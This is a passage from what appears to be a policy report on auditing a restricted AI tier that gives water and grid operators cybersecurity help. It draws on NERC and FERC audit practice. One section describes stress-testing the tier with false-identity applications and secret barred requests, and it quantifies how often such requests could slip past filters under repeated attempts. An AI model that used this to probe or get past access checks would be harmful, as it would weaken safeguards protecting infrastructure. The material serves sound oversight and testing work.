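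A misuse rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 sessions out of a million. If the two impostors from the admission example hold 50 sessions each, misuse makes up 0.01% of the total, and the auditor has only a 3% chance of seeing any of it. Raising that chance to 95% would require reading about 30,000 sessions a month, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

The 1% bound also assumes that the auditor recognises misuse every time. If the auditor misses half of it, the same clean sample shows only that misuse is below about 2%.

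Grid auditors use even smaller samples. NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) calls for 33 items from a population of more than 1,000. If all 33 are clean, the failure rate is probably below about 9%. A sample this size is enough to check whether a utility generally keeps its patch records in order, but it is nearly useless for finding two malicious accounts among 19,000.

Targeted review is much more likely to find misuse for the same amount of reading. Suppose automated flags pick out 10,000 of the million sessions, including 80 of the 100 bad ones. An auditor who reads 300 of the flagged sessions at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one case of misuse, and can then review everything else the account responsible did. Useful flags might include questions about plants outside the account's authorisation, repeated attempts at a barred request, and work on live equipment outside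 the agreed dates.

Grid auditors have long combined the two methods. The scope of an audit depends on the utility's risks and record, and "is not selected at random", according to Texas RE's *Engagement Objectives* (2026). NERC's *ERO Enterprise Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020) lets auditors use their judgement to add items, for example because of an event involving the utility, and requires them to document any departure from the standard method.

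The random sample is still worth having. NERC warns that auditors can't extend the results of a judgement-based sample to the whole population, so they need a random one to estimate how common misuse is. The random sample can also reveal kinds of misuse that the flags weren't designed to catch.

### Testing the tier with false applications and barred requests

An auditor can't tell from records how many impostors the admission checks would let in, because a successful impostor looks like any other member. The auditor could test this by submitting applications under false identities. If the auditor submitted 30 and the checks refused them all, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in ten attempts of that kind would succeed, though attempts with better forgeries might succeed more often.

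The developer's senior management would have to agree to such tests in advance without telling the reviewers. The auditor shouldn't use a real utility's name without its permission, and would need legal advice before using anything that resembled a government document. Any account opened this way should close as soon as the developer approves it. The auditor should also send honest applications from a few volunteer utilities with little paperwork, because a developer could pass the first test by refusing everyone.

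A second set of tests would check that barred requests stay blocked. Developers often change their models and filters, and a change meant to reduce mistaken refusals may also let something dangerous through. After each change, the auditor could run the same barred requests at every level of the tier, together with legitimate ones that the model should answer. The requests would have to stay secret so that nobody could train a model to pass the tests.

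An audit can find no failures even when some barred requests would get through. If one barred attempt in 200 succeeded, a test of 300 would still see every one blocked more than a fifth of the time. At that rate, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The tier should therefore also respond to repeated attempts by pausing the risky abilities and having a person review the account.

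### How far grid audits are a precedent

The critical infrastructure protection (CIP) audits of the North American power grid are the nearest working model, and they happen in private. Auditors first request procedures and lists of equipment and people, then detailed evidence about a sample of the listed items, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026). Utilities upload the files to a protected store, the Secure Evidence Locker. On the forms, they state, among other things, whether vendors can reach a site remotely and whether anything there has a dial-up connection. Asking the town about dial-up connections would have revealed its modem.

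A tier could copy the two-step request, because it lets the auditor see full details for a few accounts without collecting them for all. It could also copy the use of different kinds of evidence. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, advice from another of the grid's regional bodies, distinguishes between auditors' own observations, documents, and what people tell them, and adds that a large volume of evidence can't make up for poor quality. An auditor could ask to see a few background checks instead of taking applicants' word for them, and could visit a few test beds to check whether they are isolated. NERC's handbook suggests visiting four sites if there are five or more, though auditors can visit fewer if time or distance requires it.

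Each year FERC publishes an anonymised summary of findings from its own audits, so that utilities that weren't audited can learn from them. An AI developer could likewise publish the numbers of applications, refusals, appeals, withdrawals and confirmed cases of misuse, without naming any plant.

Other features of the grid audits wouldn't transfer. Utilities get 120 days' notice of an audit, according to Texas RE's *Reliability 101*, although spot checks and investigations also exist. The long notice gives utilities time to assemble years of paperwork, but the auditor of an AI tier would read records the developer already holds and could draw them without warning. Grid audits also have the force of law, whereas a developer's tier rests on a contract. Finally, grid audits mostly check whether a utility has the required protections, while a tier also has to catch misuse within days.

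Utilities would have trouble showing that they comply with the grid's security rules if they let a cloud AI service perform some of the functions those rules cover. FERC explains that NERC's current standards predate cloud services and don't provide for them. A utility may be unable to confirm background checks on the provider's staff, for example. Auditors found that utilities generally handled protected information in the cloud properly, but two that used cloud services to control access to their sites or systems couldn't show that they met the rules. NERC is working on new standards. Until they are in force, a grid operator could more easily use an AI tier for analysis than for controlling access.

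### Who should do the auditing

The developer has to do the daily review because it has the records and can stop an account within minutes. But it shouldn't be the only reviewer, because it wants to keep its customers. *Asymmetry by Design* points out that competing developers have a commercial incentive to monitor less, since many users prefer more privacy. A developer that also sells security services could even have to judge a competitor's application for access.

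A government auditor has legal powers and may know from intelligence work that an applicant isn't what it seems. A government body can also audit infrastructure in detail without publishing the weaknesses it finds, as FERC does. Governments could also make developers more willing to serve small users. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests protecting developers from some liability if they give researchers access under agreed safeguards. However, a utility may hesitate to reveal its own mistakes to an AI model if it thinks its regulator could see the conversation, and foreign operators will have more serious worries.

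Independent auditors avoid some of these problems. The proposal for chip exporters would let either the seller's compliance team or accredited auditors check customers. But an auditor that the developer hires and can replace isn't very independent, and one that copies plant data becomes another target for thieves.

The best arrangement is probably to divide the work among the developer, an accredited audit firm and government. The developer would review flags every day. The audit firm would draw the random samples, run the tests and hear the hardest appeals, and a fund that all participating developers pay into would cover its fees. It would read plant data on the developer's systems and take away only its conclusions. Government would set the accreditation rules, receive reports of serious misuse and occasionally repeat the audit firm's work. This costs more than self-review, so it makes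 sense for demonstrations and live testing but would be excessive for help reading advisories.

### The objection about small utilities

Small utilities could reasonably object that a tier requiring registers, signed authorisations and audits will exclude the plants that most need help. The overall 5% rejection rate in the admission example could hide this. Suppose 2,000 of the honest applicants are small utilities, and 30% of them, or 600, are refused for lack of paperwork. The other 17,980 honest applicants would account for the remaining 399 refusals, a rejection rate of 2.2%. The developer should publish its rejection rate by size of utility and treat a gap like this as a fault in the checks.

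Most of the gap should be avoidable. A register entry and a phone call cost the town almost nothing, and a state regulator could vouch for dozens of utilities at once. For testing, the town could use a service run by someone else. *Asymmetry by Design* includes a scheme in which a government or developer keeps a very capable model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences. The town would get a list of problems without having to qualify for the model, though it might wait a long time. Whoever ran the service would also hold a valuable collection of plants' weaknesses, so it should delete each report once the owner has it.

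Like the subsidies for AI access, none of this helps a town that has nobody to act on the list.

### The objection about foreign operators

A foreign water company may have the same PLC as the town and the same need for help. But the developer may be unable to tell a genuine company from a front, and Anthropic has a separate worry about governments that could compel access. The preference for domestic control can be strong. FERC, for example, suggests that grid utilities keep contractors' staff, equipment and data within the continental United States.

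Nationality alone is a poor test for access. A developer could accept confirmation from a foreign regulator it has reason to trust, and use a local accredited auditor who can read the documents and visit the site. If a government might seize the operator's account, the operator could instead get finished work from a vetted security firm, without holding an account. Sanctions and export rules will still exclude some operators. Those operators can benefit indirectly, because a patch that a PLC's maker produces with AI help can protect every customer who can install it.

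Foreign operators can also object to being audited from abroad. The developer could keep each operator's records in the operator's own country and let the local auditor read them there, but it would then depend more on that auditor's honesty.

### The objection about stolen accounts

Careful admission doesn't prevent the theft of honest members' accounts. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 18,981 honest applicants admitted in the example loses control of an account during the year. That makes 19 stolen accounts, compared with the two that impostors obtained by applying. If stronger sign-in prevented nine in ten of those thefts, it would keep out about 17 intruders without refusing any applicants, while the stricter admission checks would stop only one.

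Contractors need particular attention. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that outsiders had gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview partly because one of them was a contractor for the company. Sign-in security can't stop someone who has legitimate access, so the tier also has to limit what each account can do. With those limits, a thief who took over the town's account would get help reading logs but nothing that could act on another town's controllers.

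The developer can also watch for sudden changes, such as a sign-in from a new device at an unusual hour followed by urgent questions about a controller. An operator using a colleague's laptop during a real emergency at 2 a.m. can produce the same pattern. The safest response is to suspend any help an attacker could use, keep answering questions about manual control and water testing, and call the utility's registered number.
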